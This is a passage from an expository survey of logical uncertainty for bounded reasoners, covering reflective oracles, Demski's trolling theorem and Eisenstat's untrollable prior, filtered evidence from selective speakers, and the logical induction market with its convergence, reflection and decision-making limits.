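The earlier impossibility proofs do not apply to the oracle's class of policies. John Nachbar proved that players cannot both learn to predict each other and always have a nearly best reply available if their class satisfies two further conditions. Simple changes to a policy, such as renaming the actions, must give another policy in the class, and every random policy must have a deterministic counterpart in the class that makes only moves to which the random policy gives at least some fixed probability. The oracle's class fails the second condition. One of its policies uses the oracle in round t to check whether the t-th program on a list of all programs is more likely to choose 1, and then does the opposite. This policy has no such counterpart, because every deterministic policy in the class is on the list and, in the round matching its position, makes a move to which the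 first policy gives probability zero.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young obtained a different impossibility result by adding a small random real number to each payoff. Two actions then almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players do not randomise. In Matching Pennies, players who do not randomise either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict. Wyeth and colleagues reply that there are more such payoffs than programs, so most of these games are outside their class. Within that class, the oracle can assign probabilities to programs that never halt so that two actions have exactly equal value. The reply is sound, but convergence then depends on exact ties that the oracle creates.

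### Guesses that eventually settle

No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, another program could calculate the probability that the oracle answers 1 to a query about that program with threshold 1/2, then output the opposite of the likelier answer. This program uses no randomness, so its probability of outputting 1 would be either 0 or 1. The oracle's rules would then require its answer to match the program's output, but the program would output the opposite.

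Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce an endless series of guesses at each answer that converges to the right one. Nobody can tell how close the current guess is, whereas an ordinary computable approximation comes with a known margin of error.

Leike and colleagues find such an oracle by trial and error. They list all possible queries. At stage k, their program proposes probabilities for the answers to the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 1/2^k, and runs the programs in those queries for k steps to check whether the proposal already breaks a rule. If it passes, the search moves on to a finer proposal for k + 1 queries. If no finer proposal passes, the search returns to the previous stage and tries another proposal there. It can return to any stage only finitely often, because each stage has finitely many proposals and at least one sequence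 of successively finer proposals never fails. Wyeth and colleagues extend the method to more than two symbols.

The agents' policies are then limit-computable too, so both papers describe their results as allowing approximation. Neither paper gives a bound on how fast the approximations converge. Stage 10 alone has more than 10^30 possible proposals, and an agent that acts on an early guess has no guarantee that the guess is accurate.

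### Which oracle, and whose?

The rules allow many different oracles. If the device instead turns the light on when the oracle answers that the light's probability of coming on is above 1/2, and leaves it off otherwise, an oracle that always answers 1 is correct because the light always comes on. One that always answers 0 is also correct, because the light never comes on. The rules also allow an oracle that answers 1 or 0 with equal odds, since the light then comes on with probability exactly 1/2.

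Games with several equilibria have the same feature. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and pass safely only when both keep left or both keep right. Both safe outcomes are equilibria, and Fallenstein and colleagues show that every equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. If one driver consults an oracle under which both keep left, and the other consults an oracle under which both keep right, they crash even though each has a consistent forecast of the other.

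An oracle may assign any probabilities to programs that never halt. As a result, any way of assigning probabilities to sequences, however far from computable, belongs to the class of some reflective oracle. Every oracle's class contains all the computable ways of assigning them, so an agent can learn about a computable opponent whichever oracle the agent uses. But it may be unable to learn about an opponent that consults a different oracle, because that opponent's policy may lie outside the class of the agent's own oracle.

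Meulemans and colleagues define a variant in which the oracle directly serves a universal predictor, and they prove that such an oracle exists for every suitable universal prior. The predictor's hypotheses include worlds containing other agents that use the same predictor, but those agents must also share the oracle.

Wyeth and colleagues concede that this assumption is hard to justify for people. They speculate that it may suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to defend for one agent that uses the oracle to predict both itself and its surroundings. The surroundings need not consult the oracle, as long as some program in the class describes them.

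## Treating proofs and reports as observations, 2016 to 2020

No program can compute a reflective oracle, so an agent on a real computer has to learn mathematical facts gradually, from its own calculations or from proofs that others show it. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks readers for the 10^100th digit of π. An agent might give each possible value probability 1/10, and a proof that the digit is 7 would then change its beliefs much as a sensor reading would. Abram Demski and several colleagues asked whether an agent could treat proofs the same way as sensor readings, by giving each possible proof a probability in advance and conditioning on the proofs it sees.

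The standard axioms give every logical truth probability 1 from the start, so an agent that satisfies them cannot become more confident in a theorem by seeing its proof. Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, argues that norms for real agents should require only what some program could do in principle, with no limit on time or memory. If no program could meet a norm, agents are not obliged to meet it.

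No computable agent can know all logical truths, even about whole numbers. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for whole numbers. Call a sentence refutable if PA proves its negation. No program can take any sentence as input, always halt, and answer "yes" to every theorem of PA and "no" to every refutable sentence. An agent that computed probability 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable sentence would give us such a program, which could answer "yes" when the probability was above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. A computable agent must therefore be unsure of some theorems, and it can learn something when it sees them proved.

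### Conditioning on a proof

Earlier systems of logical probability conditioned on sensor readings but handled proofs differently, for example by adding the proved sentence as an axiom and recalculating all the probabilities. Demski called this the two-update problem. *The Two Update Problem Part 3* points out that adding a sentence as an axiom can give quite different results from conditioning on it.

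*The Two Update Problem Part 2* examines whether an agent could instead start out ignorant of logic and learn all of it by conditioning. In the simplest version, every sentence has probability 1/2, independently of the others. A proof of one sentence then leaves all other sentences at 1/2, even its most obvious consequences, so the agent must also condition on the logical relations between sentences. This prior also gives probability 2^(−n) to the first n theorems of PA all being true, and therefore probability zero to all of PA's theorems being true.

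Demski's reason for wanting proofs to count as ordinary evidence came from updateless decision theory. In *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, Omega again asks for $100 because of a digit of π. An agent that has worked out the digit cannot be sure of its reasoning, because it may be inside the simulation Omega uses to predict it, where Omega could have tampered with that reasoning. This is another reason to judge policies by a prior that does not yet include the digit. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* adds that when possible worlds hardly affect one another, an updateless agent should behave like one that updates. Demski inferred that the agent's beliefs after a proof should equal its prior conditioned on that proof.

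To plan for seeing a proof of x, the agent needs a prior that gives x probability 1 conditional on □x, where □x means "PA proves x". The agent must therefore accept "if □x, then x" for every sentence x. Löb's theorem allows this as long as the agent's theory is stronger than PA. Demski used a decidable logic called GLS, which contains this principle. He also required every theorem to have nonzero probability, because otherwise the agent could not condition on its proof.

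### Moving a belief with true theorems

A proof can lower the probability of a sentence without refuting it. Demski's example is the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory. It implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this conclusion absurd may trust the axiom less after learning that the axiom implies it.

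Suppose an agent gives x probability 0.8 and thinks that, if x is true, y is as likely to be true as false. It then sees a proof that x implies y:

| Case | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | 0.4 | 0.667 |
| x and not y | 0.4 | 0 |
| not x | 0.2 | 0.333 |

The odds of x fall from 4:1 to 2:1. In general, a proof that x implies y multiplies the odds of x by P(y | x), because it removes only the cases where x is true and y is false.

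Demski's theorem states that someone who knows the agent's prior can always find more proofs like this one. He called the practice trolling. In the simplest version, the agent meets four conditions:

- a program can compute its probabilities
- they respect propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"
- every theorem of PA has positive probability
- the agent conditions on each theorem it sees

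For any sentence x with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, a speaker who states only theorems of PA can push the probability of x as close to 0 or 1 as they like.

The proof, mainly due to Scott Garrabrant, uses the fact that no program can separate theorems from refutable sentences. If P(y | x) were above 1/2 for every theorem y and at most 1/2 for every refutable sentence, the agent's own program would separate them. So either some theorem has probability at most 1/2 given x, or some refutable sentence c has probability above 1/2 given x, in which case the theorem "not c" has probability below 1/2. Either way, some theorem y has P(y | x) of at most 1/2.

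Because y is a theorem, "x implies y" is also a theorem. When the speaker states it, the odds of x fall by at least half. The agent's new probabilities still meet the four conditions, so the speaker can find another theorem and repeat the step. To raise the probability of x, the speaker does the same to "not x". If each theorem exactly halves or doubles the odds, ten theorems lower the probability of x from 0.8 to below 0.004, and another sixteen raise it to 0.996.

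The speaker states "x implies y" instead of y because a proof of y would also remove cases in which x and y are both false, so the odds of x might not change. The agent does not consider any of the speaker's statements improbable. In the table, it gave "x implies y" a probability of 0.6 before it saw the proof.

Demski first proved the theorem for agents that condition on □y instead of y and accept the principle "if □x, then x". In this version, the speaker manipulates the probability of the sentence "PA does not refute x". Since x implies this sentence, x can never be more probable than the sentence, and lowering the sentence's probability also lowers that of x. The conditions on x are slightly stricter in this version, but some sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes never stop meeting them. The speaker can make the agent's probabilities for these sentences swing between nearly 0 and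 nearly 1 forever.

The theorem also covers sentences that PA eventually proves or refutes, so it matters even to someone who doesn't care what an agent believes about sentences that no proof will ever settle. Until PA proves or refutes a sentence, an agent can be very confident in the wrong answer. Demski worried less about malicious speakers than about an agent's own theorem prover, which might happen to find proofs in a misleading order.

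### Predicting the speaker

An agent that proves a theorem before the speaker states it has nothing left to update on. A fast enough agent is therefore safe, provided it does not reorder its search to anticipate the speaker, because the speaker would then be choosing the order.

An agent might also protect itself by predicting what the speaker will state next, because a statement it was nearly certain to hear hardly moves its beliefs. Whether this is enough depends on how quickly its predictions improve. If successive theorems multiply the odds of x by 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, the odds never fall below half their original value. The factors 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on also approach 1, but more slowly, and they drive the odds toward zero.

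In a second post, Demski showed that prediction cannot work for a sentence x that PA leaves open. The speaker does not even need to know the agent's prior. It is enough to go through all the theorems of PA in any order, y1, y2, y3 and so on, and state "x implies y1", then "x implies y2", and so on. After n statements, the odds of x have changed by the factor

P(y1 and y2 and ... and yn | x)

If this factor stayed above some positive number forever, a program that drew sentences at random according to the agent's probabilities would have a positive chance of producing a consistent theory that includes PA and settles every sentence. No program has such a chance, so the factor falls to zero, and so does the probability of x.

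An agent with a computable and coherent prior cannot become certain of the pattern in the speaker's order quickly enough. This holds even if the order is very simple, the agent has far more computing power than the speaker, and its designers build in a bounded version of Solomonoff's method for detecting patterns. Any finite list of theorems has positive probability under the agent's prior, but all the theorems together have probability zero, as they did when every sentence had probability 1/2.

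During a discussion of the first theorem at MIRI, someone suggested that the problem was updating on information without considering its source. A person who sees balls from a ball pit should draw different conclusions about the colors in the pit depending on whether the balls were picked at random or by color. Likewise, an agent that expected to hear mainly evidence against x would have less reason to react to that evidence. At the time, Demski had no good way to model this.

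### Planning with later beliefs

Demski also came to think that his coherence condition was based on a mistake. His argument required a prior that accounts for the possibility that the agent will later have a proof of x, but GLS provides a prior that accounts for the possibility of □x, the statement that PA proves x. The agent can still imagine a future in which it has what looks like a proof of x even though PA does not prove x. To prevent this, the designer would have to connect the agent's theorem prover directly to its beliefs. The agent would then trust its own prover in a way that it would not trust an identical prover on another computer, and Demski had wanted it to treat both alike.

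Demski's larger mistake was to assume that two senses of endorsing one's later beliefs go together. In the first sense, an agent endorses its later beliefs if they will equal its present probabilities conditional on the evidence. In the second, it endorses them if, knowing what they would be, it would already choose the plans they recommend. The second kind of endorsement follows from the reflection principle alone, which an agent can satisfy without conditioning.

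Suppose an agent knows that it will see a proof of E tomorrow and then spend the day calculating. It expects to end the day with a probability for A of either 0.9 or 0.3, each equally likely, and it trusts the calculation. Today its probability for A given E is 0.6, the average of the two. Its probability at the end of tomorrow will not be 0.6, so it will not have conditioned on E alone. Yet if someone told it today that the calculation would end at 0.9, it would adopt 0.9 now and plan accordingly.

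The two kinds of endorsement coincide if the agent is certain how it will react to each piece of evidence, but an agent that is still working out the consequences of what it knows is not certain of this. I think this considerably weakens the case for learning logic only by conditioning, the assumption that made trolling possible. It leaves open what other rule the agent should use, though logical inductors supply one.

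### Sentences drawn from a fixed distribution

Sam Eisenstat still had the agent update by conditioning, but changed what it conditions on. Demski presented the result in *An Untrollable Mathematician* in 2018. The prior used there is a reinterpretation of one that, according to *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Demski had proposed in 2012.

The prior starts with a probability distribution μ that gives every sentence some positive probability. An announcer draws sentences one after another from μ and discards any that contradicts those already announced. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears somewhere in the endless list of announcements. The 2012 version used the draws only to define the probabilities, but Eisenstat treats them as a model of the order in which the agent will see proofs. If the agent's fifth proof is a proof of S, the agent conditions on "the fifth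 announcement is S", which contains more information than S does.

A sentence counts as contradictory here only if propositional logic alone can show the conflict. The announcer cannot follow "A and B" with "not A". But if it takes a clever argument to show that B implies "not A", the announcer may still announce both A and B, unless it has already announced that implication. A program can check for these conflicts, though the time it needs grows exponentially, and it can calculate the agent's probabilities to any accuracy. Because the check is limited, the prior gives some weight to combinations of sentences that are impossible.

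Suppose that μ(A) = 0.01 and μ(not A) = 0.02, and that the announcements so far have settled neither sentence. The chance that A comes next is at least 0.01, since discarding other sentences can only raise it. The probability that A appears at some point is therefore at least 0.01 too. In the same way, "not A" has probability at least 0.02, and A and "not A" cannot both appear. So, until the announcements settle A,

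0.01 ≤ P(A) ≤ 0.98

If the agent assigned A a probability of 0.8, a speaker could halve the odds of A at most eight times, because a ninth halving would lower A's probability to about 0.008.

Within these limits, implications still count as evidence. If no other sentence has any bearing on A, then whichever of A and "not A" comes first decides the matter, and A has probability 0.01 / 0.03, or 1/3. Now the agent sees a proof that A implies B, where B and "not B" each have weight 0.05 in μ. An announcement of "not B" would now rule out A as well. If B came first, A would return to 1/3. Ignoring longer sentences, the probability of A is now

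(0.01 + 0.05 × 1/3) / (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.05) ≈ 0.21

A proof of B would bring the probability of A back to 1/3. Many such implications could bring it close to 0.01 but not below, because A could always be announced next.

#### Convergence

The agent's beliefs about each sentence also converge, even if no proof ever decides the sentence. Suppose the agent only ever sees theorems of PA, and PA neither proves nor refutes A. Some large finite set of sentences, including A, carries all but 0.0005 of the weight in μ. The imagined announcer is then about twenty times as likely to draw A as to draw a sentence outside the set, so A is very probably settled before any outside sentence can affect it. A finite set has only finitely many logical relations, so after some time the agent has seen all the theorems about them that it will ever see, and later theorems hardly change its belief in A.

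The limit of the agent's beliefs depends on which sentences it eventually sees, not on their order. If it eventually sees every theorem of PA, its beliefs approach a distribution that gives all of them probability 1. This distribution is uncomputable, although a program can compute the agent's beliefs at every stage.

All of this holds even when a malicious speaker chooses the order of the sentences. The agent reasons as if the sentences came from μ, whether or not they do. One reader thought this avoided the problem a little too easily, since the agent never learns anything about the speaker's habits. Another compared the agent to someone who watches a speaker reveal one blue block after another and keeps the same expectations about the color of the next.

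#### How much can still swing

Another objection is that, whatever range of swings one considers harmful, μ can rule it out for only finitely many sentences. The weights in μ add up to one, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a weight above 0.01, and the guaranteed lower bound for every other sentence is 0.01 or less. The commenter who raised this found it especially unnatural because arithmetic contains infinite families of sentences that seem essentially alike, such as the successive cases of an induction, and μ has to give a few of them more weight than the rest.

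Another commenter asked whether the agent's beliefs about unproved sentences carry any information if a speaker can move them almost at will. The reply was that the beliefs are still probabilities over propositionally consistent possibilities, and that they converge. This improves on the trolled agent, whose beliefs about a single sentence can swing forever. But convergence can take arbitrarily long, so at any given time the speaker can still badly mislead the agent about some sentences.

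The prior is also poor at learning patterns, because an announcer who draws each sentence independently, apart from avoiding contradictions, has zero probability of producing any particular infinite sequence. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, also from 2018, tried to correct this by drawing programs that print lists of sentences, so that some computable infinite sequences would have positive probability.

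### Speakers who choose what to report

Bayesians already have a standard treatment of speakers who tell the truth selectively. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a clever arguer who wants to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer must say only true things but can leave things out. He mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. The buyer should condition on the arguer's choice to mention the stamp and wonder what other signs he left out.

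Zack Davis gives a numerical example in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019). A coin lands heads either 2/3 or 1/3 of the time, and someone who never lies tosses it ten times and reports that tosses 4, 6 and 9 were heads. Suppose both biases were equally likely beforehand. If the speaker picked those three tosses without regard to the results, each report doubles the odds of a bias towards heads, so the odds reach 8:1. If the speaker's policy is to report every head and no tails, the other seven tosses were tails, and the odds are 16:1 in favor of a bias towards tails.

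To reason this way, a listener needs probabilities both for X and for "the speaker claims X". In 2020 Demski, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, argued that this leads to trouble when the claims are about mathematics. He labelled the result "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and gave a sketch of a proof. It concerns a Bayesian listener who hears a series of claims, and it holds that four properties cannot go together:

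1. The listener has a rich hypothesis space, so that any program might be generating the speaker's claims.
2. The listener believes that the speaker is honest. Given that the speaker claims X at some time, X has probability 1, provided the claim had positive probability.
3. The listener is minimally consistent, so that a sentence and its negation do not both have probability above 1/2.
4. A program can compute the listener's probabilities.

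One hypothesis is that the speaker is stating the theorems of PA in a particular order. A program can do this, so the hypothesis has some positive prior probability, say 2^(−30). If the speaker's claims fit the hypothesis, and the other hypotheses together give each claim a probability of 1/2, then each claim doubles the odds of the hypothesis. After 31 claims, its probability is about 2/3.

Under the hypothesis, the speaker is certain to claim any given theorem T of PA eventually, even if it takes a billion years. The listener therefore gives probability at least 2/3 to "the speaker will claim T" and, since the speaker is honest, at least 2/3 to T. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so by consistency every refutable sentence has probability below 1/2. If the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to one, every refutable sentence has probability at most 1/3. A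 program that calculated the listener's probabilities and compared them with 1/2 would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. No program can do this, so the listener's probabilities are not computable after all.

After hearing only 31 claims, the listener already has an opinion on every theorem of arithmetic. Eisenstat's prior avoids this because it treats each announcement as a fresh draw from μ, so a listener using it never becomes confident that the speaker is listing the theorems of PA.

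### Objections and replies

A commenter did not see why the listener must know what the theorems are. The listener could be confident that the speaker is listing the theorems of PA and still believe, wrongly, that "not T" is on the list and T is not. The listener might then give "the speaker will claim T" a probability of 0.01.

Demski answered that the hypothesis is a specific program, not the vague idea that the speaker is doing arithmetic. If that program prints T as its nth sentence, then T has probability 1 at step n given the hypothesis, even if no one has run the program that far. Bayesian theory treats all the consequences of a hypothesis as immediately available, so it cannot express that a consequence has probability 1 but is not yet available to the agent.

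The commenter then suspected that the result had little to do with honesty or selective reporting. The trouble seemed to start when the listener could reason now about everything an endless process will ever print, which would be too much to ask of a listener whether or not the speaker was honest. On this reading, a listener can have a perfect model of a speaker only if the speaker is smaller than the listener.

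Demski agreed that a Bayesian cannot avoid such reasoning but thought this diagnosis was incomplete. Each of his assumptions allows the listener to have a perfect model of the speaker among its hypotheses, and the impossibility does not follow unless the speaker is honest. A listener who only predicts the speaker's next claim can run the speaker's program one step further. If the speaker is honest, though, a claim it will make much later bears on a sentence to which the listener must already assign a probability. Demski conceded that the result would be better framed as a limit on how far one can enrich Eisenstat's prior, and said he had written about selective reporting because that was where he had run into the problem.

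Another commenter proposed weakening the belief in honesty, so that the listener would trust the speaker only as far as the available computing power allows. Demski considered this a radical departure from the usual treatment, in which observing X always implies X. An outside observer would see the listener as approximating the hypothesis that the speaker is honest, but the listener itself cannot consider the possibility that the speaker is perfectly honest. Demski would have preferred a listener that could suspect the speaker of being perfectly honest and then use approximations to work out what follows.

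He found it striking that no bounded Bayesian can represent a hypothesis as simple as "Carol's answers are correct". He compared this to someone who relies on a calculator or a notepad for information and has to believe what it shows without being able to work it out themselves.

In the same exchange, the commenter who had suggested weakening honesty recast the problem as a game. Bob and Carol take turns asking Alice questions. Alice answers, receives a reward if she is right, and then hears the correct answer. If she learns that both of them are honest, she can remember every answer and get any repeated question right, whoever asks it. If she learns how to simulate Carol as the game goes along, she can also answer every question that Carol asks. Each of these is an incomplete hypothesis, which predicts only some of what Alice will observe, and a program can act on either one. But if Bob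 asks a question that Carol will not reach for a million years, Alice would have to simulate Carol a million years ahead to answer him using both hypotheses together.

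## Giving up a single fixed prior: logical induction and sets of probabilities

Once Alice had learned that Carol was honest, she could use that pattern without knowing what Carol would ask next. A hypothesis in a Bayesian prior can't describe only such a pattern, because it must give a probability to every observation. Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism can both represent the pattern by itself. In logical induction, many small programs bet against a shared set of probabilities, and their bets correct it. Each program may track only one pattern. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions that share the pattern and may differ in everything else.

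### A market in sentences

Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published the theory in 2016. *Logical Induction* describes a reasoner who fills in a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence of a formal language and a column for each day. Each entry is a price between 0 and 1. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.75 represents a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a theorem prover adds sentences to a list as it proves them. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

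A logical inductor's prices are supposed to become accurate before the prover settles the statements. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA cannot prove this in general. PA can prove it for any single input n from a record of the program's run, but the prover may not find that proof until long after day n. Even so, the price on day n of the nth such statement approaches 1 as n grows. The paper compares this to G. H. Hardy, who began to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new unproved claims after checking enough earlier ones. The prices for the three outputs also eventually add up to about 1, even when nobody can tell which output is right. For remote digits of π that no efficient method can predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 0.1.

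*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, contrasts these prices with programs such as FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. FairBot only checks whether a statement has been proved within the time allowed, so it has no intermediate degrees of confidence.

### What it means to exploit the prices

A trader is a program that calculates how many shares to buy or sell each day from the prices up to and including that day's. Its running time on day n must be bounded by a polynomial in n. Its holdings have a value under each assignment of truth values that propositional logic allows, given the sentences proved so far. A trader exploits the market if, over all days, these values never fall below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. The market is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it.

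Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 0.5 forever. A trader could buy one share a day, risking 50 cents each time until the sentence was proved, and then gain 50 cents every day after that. Traders can also profit from sentences that PA can neither prove nor disprove. If PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B, and the prices of A and B are 0.2 and 0.3, then ten shares of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10 once "A or B" is proved.

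This demand is weaker than the one in the classical Dutch book arguments, because the bookmaker must be an efficient program and must keep winning to exploit the agent. In the classical arguments, a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the agent has missed can guarantee a profit, so only a logically omniscient agent is safe.

Even so, the criterion implies that every price converges, whatever order the theorems arrive in, whereas a speaker could make the beliefs of Demski's trolled agent swing forever. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could gain at least 20 cents each time by buying low and selling high, without ever holding more than one share. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable sentence.

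### Setting the prices

Each day's trades and prices depend on each other. To resolve this circularity, the paper requires a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader may gradually buy less as a price rises from 0.49 to 0.5 and then gradually sell more, but it may not jump from buying to selling at 0.5. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must therefore do neither at some price in between.

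A program called the market maker looks for such prices. The trader's strategy for the day determines an adjustment that raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, stopping at 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a simpler relative of Kakutani's, guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot gain. The market maker searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, however the sentences turn out, so its total gain over all days is at most $1.

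The market has to withstand every trader at once, so another program, the trading firm, combines them into one. It lists all the efficient traders and makes copies of each with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The copy of trader k with budget b trades at a scale of 2^(−k−b), and the first n traders take part on day n. Together, the scaled copies can lose at most $2. Since the firm gains at most $1, no copy can gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars before scaling. For the copy of the tenth trader with a $5 budget, the limit is $98,304. The criterion requires only that the limit be finite, but a market that can lose this much to the tenth trader may be wrong for a long time.

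### Sensor readings alongside theorems

The sentences can also describe observations. *Logical Induction* suggests reserving some of the basic sentences for the bits of a webcam image. As the image arrives, statements such as "bit 7 is 1 and bit 8 is 0" join the list of proved sentences, and traders can bet on patterns in the image, in arithmetic or in both together. For bits that the theory implies nothing about, the limiting prices give every finite sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's prior gives it.

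An agent can also condition on a reading E by dividing the price of "A and E" by the price of E. If it does this with every day's prices, the result is a logical inductor for the theory with E added as an axiom. Conditioning on a sentence and adding it to the axioms can still give different prices, but both sets of prices meet the same criterion, which makes Demski's two-update problem much less serious. However, the theorem for a growing list of evidence covers only sentences that an efficient program could generate, and a real webcam's readings may not be that predictable. The paper leaves evidence outside this class to later work.

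Assigning an observation a price of zero does no lasting harm. The market does not obtain new prices by multiplying old ones, so a price can be 0 on one day and close to 1 on the next. A price also cannot converge to 0 unless the theory refutes the sentence. If the price of an unrefuted sentence converged to 0, a trader could buy one share for under 50 cents when the price fell below 1/2, another for under 25 cents when it fell below 1/4, and so on. It would accumulate unlimited shares for less than $1 in total, and since the sentence might still be true, the trader would have exploited the market.

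The agent whose theory proved that its sensor would read 1 is still no better off if the sensor reads 0, though. Once that reading joins the list, no assignment of truth values is consistent with everything on it. A trader's holdings then can't be valued, so no trader counts as exploiting the market, and any prices satisfy the criterion. Logical induction helps that agent by letting its designer leave out the axiom that caused the contradiction, since a logical inductor learns to trust its own reasoning without one.

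### The light again

Each day, the device from the first section could read the inductor's price for "the light comes on today" and switch the light on if and only if that price is below 1/2. *Logical Induction* proves that the prices for such a series of sentences converge to the threshold, here 1/2.

The prices cannot stay at exactly 1/2. If the price were 1/2 every day, the light would never come on, and a trader could sell one share a day for 50 cents and never pay anything out. If the price were always slightly below 1/2, the light would come on every day, and a trader could profit just as well by buying. So the price has to fall on both sides of 1/2, by smaller and smaller amounts. The theorem on bias guarantees that the fraction of days with light repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to 1/2.

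A price of 0.4999 still leads to light and a price of 0.5001 to darkness. A trader that bought whenever the price was 0.4999 and sold whenever it was 0.5001 would gain slightly more than 50 cents a day, but it cannot switch that abruptly because its orders must vary continuously with the price. It may react more sharply each day, but it must submit its strategy before the market maker sets the price. The market maker can then choose a price so close to 1/2 that the trader's orders would be nearly the same on either side.

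The inductor therefore still fails the test that sorts the days at exactly 1/2, and an outsider who reads the exact price can win every day. The theory gives a reason not to count this against the inductor, since every possible forecast fails that test. The reflective oracle handled the light similarly, but a program can compute the inductor's prices.

### Trust in later prices

An agent that will calculate a digit of π knows that its probability for "this digit is a 7" will end up at 0 or 1. If it now assigns the sentence probability 0.1, it should expect to end at 1 with probability 0.1. A logical inductor approaches this standard for any sequence of sentences that an efficient program can generate. Its probability for a sentence is a market price, and the price on day n gets ever closer to the price it expects on some later day, such as day 2^n. If today's price were 0.3 and the expected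 later price 0.5, traders would buy now to sell later, which would raise today's price.

A stronger theorem is, roughly, that conditional on its later price for A being above 0.95, the inductor already gives A a probability of at least 0.95, even if its current unconditional probability for A is low. This is close to the reflection principle, but it holds only approximately and in the long run. The condition also gains weight gradually as the later price rises past 0.95, instead of switching from false to true.

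Let A be the sentence "my price for A on a given later day will be below 1/2". If the later price is exactly 1/2, A is false, but the reflection principle would still require a probability of 1/2 for A given that price. A logical inductor instead gives A a probability near 0. Given only that the later price will be extremely close to 1/2, it gives A a probability of about 1/2. It can therefore trust its later prices in general and still recognise a case in which they will be wrong.

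The theorem does not cover cases like Christensen's drug or Talbott's forgotten dinner, because the later prices are by definition what the same algorithm will calculate, and no drug can alter that. If the computer running the algorithm might break down, the prices it displays may differ from those the algorithm would have calculated, and the inductor has a reason to defer only to the calculated prices.

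A logical inductor also becomes confident that its theory has no contradiction with a proof of bounded length. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, an inductor over PA assigns probability approaching 1, as n grows, to the claim on day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols. The probability it assigns to "PA is consistent", which covers proofs of every length, does not approach 1, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA does not prove that sentence.

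### Guarantees without deadlines

Nearly all of these results concern what happens eventually. If we set every price in a logical inductor to 0 on day 23, or on any finite number of days, it is still a logical inductor. An agent that runs for a hundred years could therefore have useless prices the whole time and still meet the criterion.

No program can compute in advance when the prices will become accurate, either. Suppose a program could give, for each sentence and each margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence were a theorem. One could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while also checking whether the price ever falls outside a margin after the day given for it. If the sentence is not a theorem, its price converges to something below 1, so one of the two searches would always succeed. Since no program can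 decide whether every sentence is a theorem, the day is uncomputable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no usable estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task, and no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do.

The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. To check one candidate list of prices, the market maker goes through every possible combination of truth values for the day's sentences, which is more than a billion combinations for 30 unrelated sentences. The algorithm cannot concentrate on the sentences that matter for a decision.

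On any day, the prices may violate the laws of probability. In an example from the paper, the price on day 17 is 0.12 for "A and B" and 0.01 for B alone. Dividing the first by the second would give A a probability of 12 given B, so the paper caps the result at 1. An agent that has to act on day 17 cannot wait for the traders to correct the prices.

Decisions raise a further problem that more time does not fix. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between $5 and $10. Suppose the price of "I take the ten" is 0.001 and the price of "I take the ten and get nothing" is 0.0009. Conditional on taking the ten, the agent then expects nothing with probability 0.9 and $10 otherwise. That averages $1, so it takes the five. Both statements are then false, and neither share pays out. A trader who knows better can sell the second share every day, but if both prices halve daily, its gains total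 less than 0.2 cents. Both prices correctly converge to 0, but their ratio stays at the mistaken value of 0.9. The market corrects prices that lose it money, but it loses almost nothing on a mistake about an action the agent never takes.

### Testing a hypothesis by acting on it

A designer could make the agent occasionally take a random action, so that every action keeps some minimum probability. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) makes testing hypotheses part of the definition of rationality. The agent faces a sequence of decision problems, and a hypothesis assigns each problem an action and a predicted reward for taking it. Roughly, the agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and must follow those whose actions deliver the high rewards predicted.

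One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction for each decision. Each hypothesis recommends an action and bids the reward it predicts. The agent takes the action recommended by the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that overestimates the reward loses money and has to wait before it can bid high again. In the five-and-ten problem, "take the ten and get $10" outbids "take the five and get $5", earns back its bid and wins again. An untested belief that taking the ten would yield nothing therefore cannot make the agent avoid it forever.

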